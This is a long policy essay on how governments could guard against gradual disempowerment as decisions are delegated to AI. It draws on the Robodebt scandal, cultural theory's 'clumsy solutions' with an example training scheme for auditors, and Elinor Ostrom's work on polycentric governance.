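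An agency that pays disability benefits to 500,000 people might automate its decisions one stage at a time. First, software sorts the applications. A year later it recommends a decision, and the year after that it makes every decision except appeals. The agency cuts its caseworkers from 2,000 to 300. Each step saves money and perhaps reduces errors. Then parliament decides that the rules are wrong, because eligibility depends on what applicants can't do and not on what help they need. The 2,000 caseworkers knew from interviews what the rules missed, but the agency now has few people who could design or run an alternative, and it depends on a contractor who understands the software better than any minister does.

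Rittel and Webber were writing in 1973, and modern software could weaken their point because automation may make rules easier to change. An agency can update one central system overnight, whereas 2,000 caseworkers would need retraining, and AI greatly reduces the work of writing new code. But automation still makes it harder to change who decides, which matters more for gradual disempowerment.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a correction can happen but come late. From 2016, the government used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then spent six months unemployed and correctly reported no income. The average is A$500 a fortnight, so the person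 would appear to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 unemployed fortnights. The agency asked people to disprove debts like this, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, with no advanced AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such averaging did not fit the law. Recipients and journalists were publicly attacking the scheme within months of its start. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor stopped. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. The agency stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, 32 months after the tribunal ruling and almost five years after the lawyers' warning. Shortly afterwards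 it conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In May 2020 the government promised to refund 470,000 debts worth A$721 million.

Several things made the reversal possible. The law still required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income, so a court had a clear standard to apply. Publicly funded lawyers could bring a case that few recipients could have paid for. The agency had kept records of whom it had charged and how much, and the government had the money to repay them. Refunds could not undo all of the harm, however. The commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

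A more capable system might be harder to reverse, even if it made fewer mistakes. Robodebt's error was easy to understand because it came from dividing annual income by 26. If an AI system assessed disability claims from thousands of details in medical files, a lawyer might need years to show that it treated one group unfairly. By then, Parliament might also have made the system's assessments legally decisive. But a good system might spot an averaging error that tired officials had missed. Reversal depends on whether people outside the agency can prove an error and make the agency act on it.

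### How quickly AI is spreading

Robodebt lasted about three years after its launch. Whether such a delay in correcting a mistake is dangerous depends on how fast delegation to AI spreads. If AI made 5% of the important decisions in an industry and the share doubled every year, it would reach 40% in three years. If the share rose by three percentage points a year, it would reach only 14%. A three-year delay could be tolerable at the slower rate but far too long at the faster one.

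AI's capabilities have grown more like the first. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. On that trend, it would increase at least 250-fold during a government's four-year term. Abilities can also appear suddenly. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in a test called FrontierMath to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model soon solved more than 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

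Adoption has been slower. Gallup's surveys have found that many American employees use AI at work occasionally, but only a minority use it every day. The Census Bureau's surveys of American businesses have found that a minority of firms use AI. That share is rising gradually and is higher in the information sector, which includes software and publishing companies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted a gap of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. The last stage is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign buildings and retrain workers, not just replace a steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects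 to unfold over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators insist on caution. They also expect many people's jobs to shift towards supervising AI. If they are right, governments will have time for many rounds of small steps.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. They also thought AI could speed up AI research itself, which a company can do internally while the rest of the economy changes very little. New firms also complicate the comparison with electricity, since a company that starts with AI has no old factory to redesign.

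Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics later narrowed their disagreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built much more general and capable systems, and that such systems would not be normal if companies deployed them in the near future. The forecast of slow diffusion therefore holds only if such systems don't arrive soon. It remains a reasonable guide to most offices today, but is no reassurance to anyone who expects much stronger systems soon.

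American surveys so far support Narayanan and Kapoor. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, most employees still don't use AI every day. But the surveys measure how many people and firms use AI, not how many decisions they have handed over to it. A benefits agency could use one system to decide half a million cases and add almost nothing to the survey total. Small steps therefore look feasible across much of the economy, but they are riskier where one purchase can hand many decisions to AI at once.

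### Whether opposition would slow it down

People may also resist, which could slow delegation further. Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave this out. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies turning profits into political power, and give little attention to negative feedback, which counteracts a change. If people lost jobs or autonomy, they would organise, and their opposition could slow the change that provoked it.

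Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recent examples include the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage training data. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than earlier workers did. People might even react to very powerful AI before it arrives, and Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when these reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development.

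This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people passively become powerless. It applies less to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider protest but expect employers and states to become better at withstanding it. The disagreement is about how strong the opposition would be and when it would come.

Resistance to automation has had mixed results. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry kept mechanising. The Swing Riots were more successful. *Captain Swing*, by Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites on both movements, concludes that threshing machines did not return on their old scale. Hollywood writers won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI, because the studios needed scripts. Their success is evidence for resisting early, but little evidence of what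 writers could achieve once studios no longer needed them.

Robodebt also shows that opposition does not always correct mistakes promptly. The public quickly noticed the harm and correctly identified its cause, yet the scheme ran for years in a democracy with independent courts. Gradual disempowerment would usually give people a less obvious target. Workers can strike over layoffs, but it is hard to organise a protest against software that narrows the options a board sees.

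Opposition might also make things worse. Jedlička expects some people to become "AI-loyalists" because their jobs or companies depend on AI. Jedlička also accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The argument therefore gives some reason to think a smooth, worldwide slide is less likely, particularly since the European Union, China and the United States are regulating AI differently. But it gives governments little reason to assume that protest will come early enough to replace their own precautions.

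### When small steps are safe

Taken together, Lindblom's argument and the objections to it suggest four conditions for a safe small step:

1. Officials or the public can discover a mistake before later decisions depend on it.
2. The government can correct the mistake faster than the delegation spreads.
3. The staff, skills and records needed to restore the old method still exist.
4. Somebody whom the mistake harms can force the government to act.

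A hospital that lets AI draft discharge letters for six months probably meets all four conditions. Doctors see the letters, they can go back to writing their own, and a patient can complain to a regulator. Robodebt met the first and third conditions fairly well, but it failed the second for several years because the fourth was so weak. The disability agency in the earlier example would fail the third by its last stage, however accurate its decisions were.

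A government can't check these conditions for every use of AI in equal depth. In 1967, the sociologist Etzioni proposed mixed scanning, a middle way between comprehensive planning and small steps. *Policy Adoption* quotes his example of weather satellites with two cameras, a wide one that covers the whole sky roughly and a narrow one that examines whatever looks suspicious. A comprehensive planner would photograph the whole sky in detail and collect too much data to analyze. An incrementalist would look only where storms had formed recently and miss those that formed elsewhere.

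Mixed scanning also separates fundamental decisions, which set a direction, from the small ones that prepare for them or work out the details. At the start of the Korean War, the United States roughly doubled defence spending as a share of national output within about a year. Later budgets mostly adjusted the new level. Lindblom's method describes those later budgets well but would have been little help with the initial increase.

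For AI in government, the wide camera could be a yearly register of every system that makes or recommends decisions about people. Each entry would need only record how many people the system affects, how many of its decisions staff changed, and how long the agency would take to resume the work by hand. Auditors would then examine the worrying cases closely. For example, if an agency needed more than three months to resume the work, the auditors could make it handle a sample of cases without the system and see what went wrong.

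Somebody also has to decide in advance what evidence would change the policy. Kolt and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act includes ways to revise its list of high-risk uses, but that it is unclear what information would lead to a revision. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. That seems right for most uses. But where an agency could lose its last experienced staff during a delay, a fixed trigger for review is safer, even if some reviews turn out to be unnecessary. Organised learning from trials could improve the trigger later.

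Etzioni's method also has limits. The wide camera can miss a danger its designers never thought to look for. *Policy Adoption* notes that decision-makers can scan more widely when they have more power to carry out their decisions, so a government that had already lost control of its agencies might be unable to fill in the register accurately. Officials would also be tempted to call fundamental decisions routine.

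The register should therefore treat a decision as fundamental if it removes the means of reversing it, whatever its size. Cutting caseworkers from 2,000 to 1,900 is usually an ordinary budget decision. Dismissing the last 12 people who know how to assess a claim would be fundamental, so it should go to parliament before the agency sends the notices.

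## Clumsy solutions: policies built from opposed views of the problem

Supporters of clumsy solutions think a good policy would draw on all the opposed views of a problem. Officials normally try to establish which view is right, and these supporters think that is often a mistake. If a parliament had to decide whether to keep an agency's last 12 claims assessors, for example, one member might see a failure of planning and another a waste of money, while a third might suspect ministers of making it harder for poor people to complain. Supporters take their list of views from cultural theory, which holds that people organise and justify their social lives in only four basic ways.

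### Grid, group and the four outlooks

The British anthropologist Mary Douglas introduced the theory's two dimensions in *Natural Symbols* (1970). *Group* is how far commitment to a social unit constrains what people think and do. *Grid* is how far fixed roles, such as those based on rank, age or sex, constrain them. Michael Thompson, Richard Ellis and Aaron Wildavsky developed the scheme in *Cultural Theory* (1990), which links each combination of grid and group to an outlook that makes that arrangement seem sensible.

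Hierarchy is high on both group and grid, as in an army, where soldiers belong to a unit and every rank has its own duties. Individualism is low on both, as among market traders who deal with anyone they like. Egalitarianism is high on group and low on grid, as in a campaign group with loyal members and no bosses. Fatalism is low on group and high on grid, as with a delivery rider who works alone and takes instructions from an app.

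### How each outlook would describe gradual disempowerment

*The Case for Clumsiness* (Verweij, Douglas and colleagues, 2006) tells a story about climate change for each outlook, with a setting, a villain, heroes and a moral. In the hierarchical story, the villain is a lack of global planning, the heroes are scientists and civil servants, and the moral is that governments should formally agree who cuts emissions and by how much. Stories with the same four parts can be written about gradual disempowerment.

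Hierarchists would say that society is handing over its decisions with nobody in charge of the process. They would blame companies that move faster than the rules and politicians who ignore experts. They would want a strong regulator, licences for delegating important decisions and eventually a treaty.

Individualists would doubt that there is much of a problem. They would say that people use AI because it gets them what they want, and that somebody who can now afford good legal advice has gained influence. They would blame alarmists, and officials who use the alarm to get bigger budgets. If they worried about anything, it would be a monopoly or an overbearing state, and they would respond by opening the market. Greenblatt's rule on retraining would probably appeal to them.

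Egalitarians would say the owners of AI are freeing themselves from the people they used to need. They would blame the profit motive and the unequal society behind it. They would want delegation to AI to stop until companies could show it was safe, and workers and residents to have a share of the decisions as well as the income.

Fatalists would doubt that they had any influence to lose. A delivery rider, for example, already takes orders from software written by people the rider has never met. Fatalists would blame nobody in particular and would only look after themselves.

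Fatalists are easy to leave out because they rarely attend meetings, but their position is the closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In cultural theory's terms, gradual disempowerment would push nearly everyone into the fatalist's position, following rules they had no part in making and with no group to help them resist.

### What makes a solution clumsy

In 1988, the lawyer Michael Shapiro used the term "clumsy institution" for the messy but sensible way the United States chooses its Supreme Court justices. *Clumsy Solutions for a Complex World* (Verweij, Douglas and colleagues, 2006) defines clumsy solutions as policies that creatively combine all the opposing views of what the problems are and how to resolve them.

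A favourite example is the London football club Arsenal's move to a new stadium. According to Thompson and Beck (2014) in *Coping with change*, the club wanted around 2002 to expand its stadium to 60,000 seats by demolishing two streets of houses beside it. They treat the club as the individualist in the dispute and Islington Council as the hierarchist. The two might have reached a deal, but local residents objected on egalitarian grounds and helped produce a petition with thousands of signatures. Moving to the edge of London looked like the only alternative until two surveyors who supported the club found under-used land less than half a mile away. Arsenal moved there in 2006. The club got its 60,000 seats, the council kept the club and gained thousands of new homes, and the residents kept their streets.

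Thompson and Beck claim that in a clumsy solution each side gets more of what it wants than it would have got by imposing its own plan. A compromise, by contrast, might have meant demolishing one street and building 45,000 seats, so that both sides lost something. The parties didn't reach a consensus, since the residents never had to accept the club's reasons for expanding and kept complaining that the new stadium had no Underground station of its own. The outcome was also more than a list of everyone's demands, because the residents' refusal changed what the others did, and without it nobody would have looked for another site.

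Thompson and Beck argue that a clumsy solution requires that people with each outlook can make themselves heard and that the others respond to them instead of dismissing them.

### The argument for including every outlook

The case for clumsy solutions rests on three premises:

1. People with each outlook notice something real that the others miss.
2. A policy based on a single outlook will fail.
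3. People whose outlook a policy excludes will undermine it.

The first is easy to accept if it doesn't mean that every outlook is right about the facts. In the climate stories, individualists were wrong to call global warming "much ado about nothing", but they had a point about technology, since cheap solar panels have probably achieved more than appeals to use less electricity. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has accused cultural theorists of contributing to the denial of climate science. Verweij, Ney and Thompson (2022) reply in *Cultural Theory's contributions to climate science* that their theory describes how people perceive a problem, and that people abandon an outlook when events repeatedly contradict it. That defence is fair, but it means somebody has to check which parts of each story are true before combining them. Few of the relevant facts about gradual disempowerment are settled,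 so there is more reason to keep considering all four stories.

The second premise has some support. A regulator without critics may end up serving the companies it regulates, firms in an open market race to replace their staff, and a movement that needs everybody's agreement may never decide anything. But a policy based mostly on one outlook can work. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments named the chemicals and set dates for ending their production, much as a hierarchist would advise. Thompson and Beck explain its success by calling the ozone hole a tame problem, so the premise applies at most to wicked ones.

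The third premise holds only while excluded people have some leverage, such as the ability to strike or vote. Gradual disempowerment would weaken that leverage and could remove the threat that makes clumsy policies prudent today.

Even if all three premises are true, a policy that includes something from every outlook could fail because its parts cancel each other out. The only way to find out is to look at a particular policy.

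### A package for entry-level jobs

Employers in the United States have been hiring fewer people for white-collar jobs, although it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The loss of junior jobs matters for gradual disempowerment because people learn judgement in them. A trainee auditor who spends three years checking invoices is more likely, 15 years later, to notice that an AI system's tidy accounts leave out a debt. If audit firms give all the invoices to software, each firm saves money, but eventually none will employ anybody who can tell whether the software is right.

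Each outlook suggests a different remedy.

| Outlook | Preferred remedy | How it could fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The regulator requires one trainee for every ten qualified auditors | Firms hire trainees but give them no real work |
| Individualist | Firms train people as they like, and anyone who passes an open exam can practise | Firms wait for rivals to train people, then hire them away |
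| Egalitarian | All firms pay for training, and they leave junior tasks to people | Costs rise and clients move their business abroad |
| Fatalist | Nobody trusts the firms, so inspectors make random checks | The checks catch some cheating but train nobody |

Suppose a country's audit firms earn $10 billion a year. A 1% levy on their revenue would raise $100 million, enough to pay firms $20,000 a year for each of 5,000 trainees. A firm with revenue of $50 million would pay $500,000 and could earn it back by training 25 people. The regulator would set a test instead of a quota, and trainees would look for errors it had planted in a set of accounts. Firms could train people however they liked, including with AI tutors, but would receive half of each grant only if the trainee passed. Inspectors would also give some trainees a surprise second test. Trainees would have to reach their own conclusion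 on one file in ten before seeing the AI system's.

Most of these parts support one another. The levy makes firms that train nobody pay for those that do, so they have less reason to wait and hire other firms' trainees. The test makes it harder to claim a grant for a trainee who does nothing, and the surprise checks make it harder to coach people for the test alone. The files that trainees judge for themselves would also show which errors people catch and AI misses, and licensed human reviewers would need that record to defend their jobs.

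The egalitarian and individualist parts still conflict over who does the junior work. If a file takes one hour with AI and five hours for a trainee, reserving one file in ten for trainees raises the average to 1.4 hours, an increase of 40%. That would be expensive for the firms, and egalitarians would want far more files reserved, so this part of the package is an ordinary compromise.

The details of the levy could also defeat its purpose. A levy on payroll would let firms cut their bills by replacing staff with AI. Since 2017, Britain has charged large employers a payroll levy to fund apprenticeships. In the first full year, about a quarter fewer people started apprenticeships in England, and many employers spent the money on training staff they already had, including managers. The audit scheme should therefore tax revenue and pay only for people in their first professional job.

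Including several outlooks gives the package some protection against a wrong diagnosis. If high interest rates had caused the fall in hiring, hiring would recover as rates fell, and the scheme would waste money on trainees whom firms would have hired anyway, but it would do little other harm. Its larger weakness is that it trains people without creating demand for them. If clients were happy with audits done entirely by AI, the scheme would produce thousands of qualified auditors with no jobs. A law could require a person to sign every audit, but individualists would call that red tape, as employers would say of licensed reviewers. Hierarchists might reply that the country needs auditors in reserve in case the AI fails, and the debate would then be about how many to keep.

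### How well the outlooks predict what people think

The package assumes that these four outlooks cover most of what people believe. In their reply to Hansson, Verweij and colleagues cite 15 statistical studies of how people in various countries perceive climate change, and report that such studies typically find the four types adequate. But Verweij and colleagues helped develop the theory, and an early test was less encouraging.

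The review *Cultural Theory and Risk* contrasts cultural theory with the psychometric approach, which explains people's fears by features of the danger, such as how dreadful or unfamiliar it seems. Marris and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1998 by questioning 129 residents of Norwich, England. People with different outlooks worried about different risks, roughly as cultural theorists would expect, but the correlations were very low. The psychometric questions predicted people's fears far better, though they had an advantage because they were directly about the risks. Only 32% of the residents fell clearly into one of cultural theory's four types.

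Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, presents a later version of the theory that places people's worldviews on continuous scales, so somebody can be slightly egalitarian and very individualist. This probably describes people better, but it gives less support to the idea that there are exactly four views to combine. Simmons (2018), in *Using Cultural Theory to Navigate the Policy Process*, says that superficial classification often hampers applications of the theory. Calling a football club "individualist" because it is a business may be an example.

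There is less evidence about AI. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examines public discussion of ChatGPT, finds that researchers have understudied the role of culture. It cites a 2023 study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree. More individualist people had more positive attitudes to AI, as cultural theorists would predict. But egalitarians also saw more benefits in AI, which counts against the expectation that they would see it mainly as a tool of the rich. They may like what AI does now and still worry about who will own it. Seeing benefits in AI also predicted support for using it, but did not explain people's views on how to govern it.

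A better test of the four types would group people by their pattern of answers and see how many groups emerge. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) takes this approach and describes its classification as the first of its kind from a large national probability sample. But it relates views of AI risk to concerns about driving safety, and someone who fears driverless cars may not object to an AI system setting their taxes.

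Four types may also be too few, because they leave out differences unrelated to grid or group. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a proposal for governing AI's effects on culture, argues that rules based only on the values of technologically dominant groups will marginalise everyone else. It compares cultural diversity to biodiversity, as a buffer that stops one failure from spreading. This is only an analogy, but the four types can miss cultural differences. A panel could include a hierarchist, an individualist, an egalitarian and a fatalist who all speak English, and none of them might notice that an AI system works badly in Welsh. The outlooks are more useful as a checklist of objections than as a way to choose representatives.

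### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Many case studies of clumsy solutions have the same weakness as the Arsenal story, because supporters of the theory looked back at a success and called it clumsy. Thompson and Beck acknowledge that the Arsenal solution came about by accident, and without the discovery of the spare land the three-sided argument would probably have ended in deadlock. Their claim that everybody gained is a little generous, since some firms on the new site fought the compulsory purchase of their premises in court and lost.

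The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is better evidence, because cultural theorists had proposed something like it beforehand. They argued that the Kyoto Protocol, with its binding targets, was ineffective. They wanted to replace it with a non-binding treaty, alongside many national measures to make renewable energy cheaper than fossil fuels. Verweij and colleagues say the agreement closely resembles this proposal, but they don't claim to have caused it. The theorists therefore foresaw fairly well what governments would accept. That doesn't show the agreement works, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still rising ten years later.

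Ney and Verweij (2015), in *Messy institutions for wicked problems*, looked for ways to produce clumsy solutions on purpose. They examined 17 widely used decision-making methods and found six most likely to start the right kind of dialogue, seven least likely to, and four that almost met the criteria and could be improved. The comparison is useful to an official who has to choose a method, but its criteria came from cultural theory, so it shows only which methods suit that theory. Testing whether the six methods lead to better policies would take a different study, for example one that assigned them at random to towns with similar disputes.

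Thompson and Beck reject the usual advice to compare options on a single measure, such as money or lives saved, which makes success harder to judge. They argue that using any such measure shuts out everyone who cares about something else. A government could accept this and still set several measures before a policy starts. For the audit scheme, hierarchists might choose the share of trainees who pass the test, and individualists might choose the cost of each newly qualified auditor. Egalitarians might count places that go to people with no family connections in the profession, and fatalists could compare results on announced and unannounced tests. If the scheme badly missed any of these targets after five years, the government could no longer call it a clumsy success.

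### Unequal power over whose view counts

Officials can invite people of every outlook and then listen only to those who share their own. Williams, in *Envisioning Deliberation with a Cultural Theory Lens*, cites research showing that agencies were more influenced by groups whose accounts of risks and benefits resembled the agencies' own. Williams hopes to neutralise such differences in power by letting people take part in ways that suit their outlook. Individualists would answer opinion polls, egalitarians would meet in small groups, and hierarchists would hear from expert panels. Officials would choose fatalists at random, since few would volunteer, and ask them what was likely to go wrong.

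This would help with Thompson and Beck's first condition, because more people would be heard, but much less with the second, because an agency could run all four formats and ignore three of the results. Consultation could even make exclusion look fair. An AI company that met with unions, customers and residents before replacing its staff could call the decision inclusive regardless of what they had said.

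Arsenal had to respond to its neighbours because it needed planning permission from councillors, who needed votes, but an audit firm can stop hiring trainees without anyone's permission. A government could create a similar need for approval by giving trainees, clients, firms and the regulator equal numbers of seats on the board that runs the training scheme, and by making firms' grants depend on the board approving their plans. If each group could veto a plan, the board might never approve anything, so the law could require two groups to object before a plan went back for revision.

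## What polycentric governance is and what it requires

The training board for auditors would bring opposing groups together to make one decision. Polycentric governance lets different groups make their own decisions under shared rules. If one group stops caring whether people are involved, others can still act. This makes it an attractive way to deal with gradual disempowerment, because nobody knows which institutions will be the first to stop depending on people. But polycentric governance requires more than a large number of institutions.

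### From scientists to police departments

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of polycentricity in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Aligica and Tarko (2012) write in *Polycentricity* that he thought science succeeds because of how scientists organise themselves. They choose their own problems, read one another's results and adjust their work. They all aim to find the truth, but no authority could direct them to it, because nobody knows it in advance. Polanyi used a similar argument about markets against central economic planning.

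Ten years later, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) applied the idea to American cities. A metropolitan area could contain dozens of towns, counties, school districts and water boards. Reformers wanted to merge them into larger units, and Ostrom and his colleagues report that critics called the existing arrangement "organized chaos". The three replied that no single size suits every public service. A town can run its own police patrols, for example, but a crime laboratory is cheaper if many towns share it.

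Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist married to Vincent, tested these claims in the 1970s by studying police departments. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she turned to fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and in 2009 she shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics. In her last years she wrote about climate change. *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (McGinnis, 2016) summarises her view that climate change has causes and effects at every scale, from the household to the planet, so only policies at all those scales can deal with it. She thought cities didn't need to wait for a global treaty, since a city that cuts traffic also gets cleaner air.

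### What the definition includes and excludes

Aligica and Tarko define polycentricity as a system of many decision centres that have limited, independent powers and operate under an overarching set of rules. They identify three conditions that every case must meet:

1. The centres put different ideas into practice instead of only proposing them.
2. They make everyday decisions without needing a higher level's approval.
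3. People under the shared rules find them useful enough to have a reason to follow them.

Suppose a country has 200 hospitals, and each decides which diagnoses to delegate to AI. One hospital lets AI read chest X-rays alone, while another has a radiologist check each one. Neither needs the health ministry's permission, but a national law requires every hospital to report serious errors and lets patients sue. Doctors report honestly because they learn from other hospitals' errors. This system would be polycentric. If the ministry chose one AI system and one checking procedure for all of them, the hospitals would no longer be separate centres for this purpose, even if they kept their own boards.

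Under decentralisation, by contrast, a central government hands out tasks that it can usually take back. Federalism is closer to polycentricity, and Vincent Ostrom regarded the American constitution as a polycentric experiment. But McGinnis argues that a strictly federal system, in which every unit is part of a larger one under a single national authority, is not fully polycentric. A polycentric system also includes companies, charities, professional bodies and special districts that cross borders, such as a board that manages a river for two states.

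Companies in a market also adjust to one another, but mainly through prices and contracts. McGinnis therefore treats a competitive market as a polycentric system reduced to one kind of interaction. Markets also need someone to enforce contracts and protect property. If the 200 hospitals competed with no courts and no duty to report errors, patients could hardly tell which ones had dismissed too many doctors.

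Polycentric governance is hardest to distinguish from fragmented governance, since both involve many authorities with overlapping responsibilities. McGinnis calls a fragmented system "proto-polycentric" once the authorities adjust to one another by competing, cooperating or making agreements. It becomes fully polycentric when these adjustments produce a stable order and let people carry out each task at a suitable scale. The shared rules are easy to overlook. McGinnis quotes Vincent Ostrom's admission, in a 1972 paper also called *Polycentricity*, that the 1961 article had "seriously neglected" Polanyi's emphasis on them.

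If a system counts as polycentric only when it works well, as in McGinnis's last step, no failure can ever count against polycentric governance. It is safer to call a system polycentric if its centres are independent, share rules and adjust to one another, and then to find out how well it works.

### Why several centres might do better than one

One proposed advantage of polycentric governance is that it uses local knowledge. *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance* (McGinnis, 2011) argues that institutions should work better when people who know local conditions choose them, and communities should see them as more legitimate. A rural hospital with one radiologist, for instance, may need a different rule on AI from a city hospital with 40.

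Several centres can also try different things at once. If groups of hospitals tested five ways of checking AI diagnoses at the same time, the country could learn as much in one year as it would in five if a ministry tested one method a year. This works only if the hospitals publish comparable results, which experimentalist governance tries to ensure through peer review.

A third advantage is backup. Suppose five agencies examine an AI system, and each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they all rely on the same company's test. Agencies that look separate may therefore provide little backup if they buy their AI from the same supplier.

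People may also be able to leave. Residents who dislike a town's services can move, and a small town can switch to another contractor, so officials have a reason to listen. But moving costs money, and a patient who wants a human doctor can change hospitals only if another hospital still employs one.

### Evidence from the police

Elinor Ostrom's team began in Indianapolis, where they compared neighbourhoods served by small independent police departments with similar neighbourhoods served by the city's large department. They then studied Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. The team also analysed a survey of people in 109 cities. They found no case in which a large centralised department did better than smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across several measures.

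In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker compared Chicago's police with two neighbourhood-sized departments that served Black residents. The Chicago police received 14 times as much funding, according to Shareable's *What Nobel Laureate Elinor Ostrom's early work tells us*. Residents of the small communities still reported service that was generally about as good or better.

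A larger study of 80 metropolitan areas found that police departments rarely duplicated one another's work, and that the most efficient ones produced more with the same resources in areas with many departments. But small size was not always an advantage, since areas also did better when only a few organisations ran radio communications and crime laboratories, as the 1961 argument would predict.

These studies refuted the general claim that merging departments improves policing. They are weaker evidence that polycentric policing is fair, because much of the data came from residents' opinions and people partly choose where they live. In 2015 the US Justice Department found that police in Ferguson, a small city in the St Louis area, had put raising money from fines ahead of public safety and had violated the rights of Black residents in particular. Moving to a neighbouring town would not have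 helped residents much, since several of those towns also relied heavily on fines.

### Eight principles for managing a commons

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to stop people from using, and each person's use leaves less for everyone else. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people will ruin such a resource. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets all the profit from the cow, while everybody shares the damage to the grass. The usual conclusion was that only private ownership or government control could prevent this.

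Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had avoided it for generations under rules of their own. She first hoped to identify the specific rules that worked, but they varied too much from place to place. Instead, she found eight general features that long-lasting systems tended to share and failed ones tended to lack:

1. **Boundaries.** Users know who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. **Fit.** The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
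3. **Participation.** Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
4. **Monitoring.** Users, or people accountable to them, check both the resource and how much everyone takes.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. **Recognition.** The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
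8. **Nesting.** If the resource belongs to a larger system, local bodies work within larger ones.

The eighth principle connects these communities to polycentric governance. A village can allocate the water in its own canal, but it needs an agreement with the villages upstream.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies that had tested the principles and found the principles well supported. Their earlier working paper, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), covered 112 studies, about two-thirds of which confirmed the pattern, according to Elinor Ostrom. This is good support for a theory about such varied places, but researchers chose which cases to study, and a feature that successful systems share did not necessarily make them succeed.

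More direct comparisons also favour self-government. In a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers tended to grow more rice, share water more evenly and stay in better repair than those run by the government. In a field experiment in Colombia, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis asked villagers to decide how much time to spend harvesting from a shared forest. Some groups could talk between rounds, while others faced an official limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding it. The groups that could talk took less from the forest. Weak outside enforcement can apparently be worse than letting people make their own agreement.

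### Six ways polycentric governance fails

McGinnis lists six common failures. The AI examples here are illustrations.

1. **Structural inequities.** Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large, scattered ones. Five AI companies can agree on a lobbying campaign faster than five million office workers can.
2. **Incremental bias.** With so many bodies able to block a change, mostly small ones get through. Hospitals might adjust their checking procedures every year while nobody decides how many doctors the country should keep.
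3. **High complexity.** People can't tell who is responsible. A patient harmed by an AI diagnosis might have to deal with a hospital, an insurer, a software company and two regulators.
4. **Deep structural fissures.** Each field of policy becomes closed to outsiders. Health officials could learn how to catch careless reliance on AI, and court officials might never hear about it.
5. **Coordination failures.** Everyone would benefit from coordination, but each body would rather leave the work to another.
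6. **Lack of normative clarity.** The centres pursue different goals, and some groups may organise to exploit others.

McGinnis thinks problems in a polycentric system can often be remedied from within, because a group blocked in one place can try another. In his example, American environmental policy, no single body planned the whole process. National laws set minimum standards, campaigners publicised which companies polluted, customers took notice, and some companies began competing to look greener.

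Such remedies depend on the centres staying independent of one another. McGinnis suggests that opponents of a monopoly in one part of society can use resources from the others. If AI companies dominated the economy, for example, courts and voters could still restrain them. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies to use their economic power to influence the state. Vincent Ostrom's theory allows for both outcomes. According to Aligica and Tarko, he thought that polycentric order in one area creates pressure for it in others. They add that concentrated power might spread in the same way. Nobody has established which tendency would be stronger with AI.

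McGinnis also considers what polycentric governance needs to last. People must be able to form new groups and leave old ones easily, and public authorities have to keep organising easy. Each generation must also learn how to govern itself, largely by practising. AI could help with the first two. With its help, a tenants' association might draft in an hour a legal objection that would once have required a lawyer. But if its members let AI agents do all the negotiating, they may never learn how to reach an agreement with a landlord or with one another.

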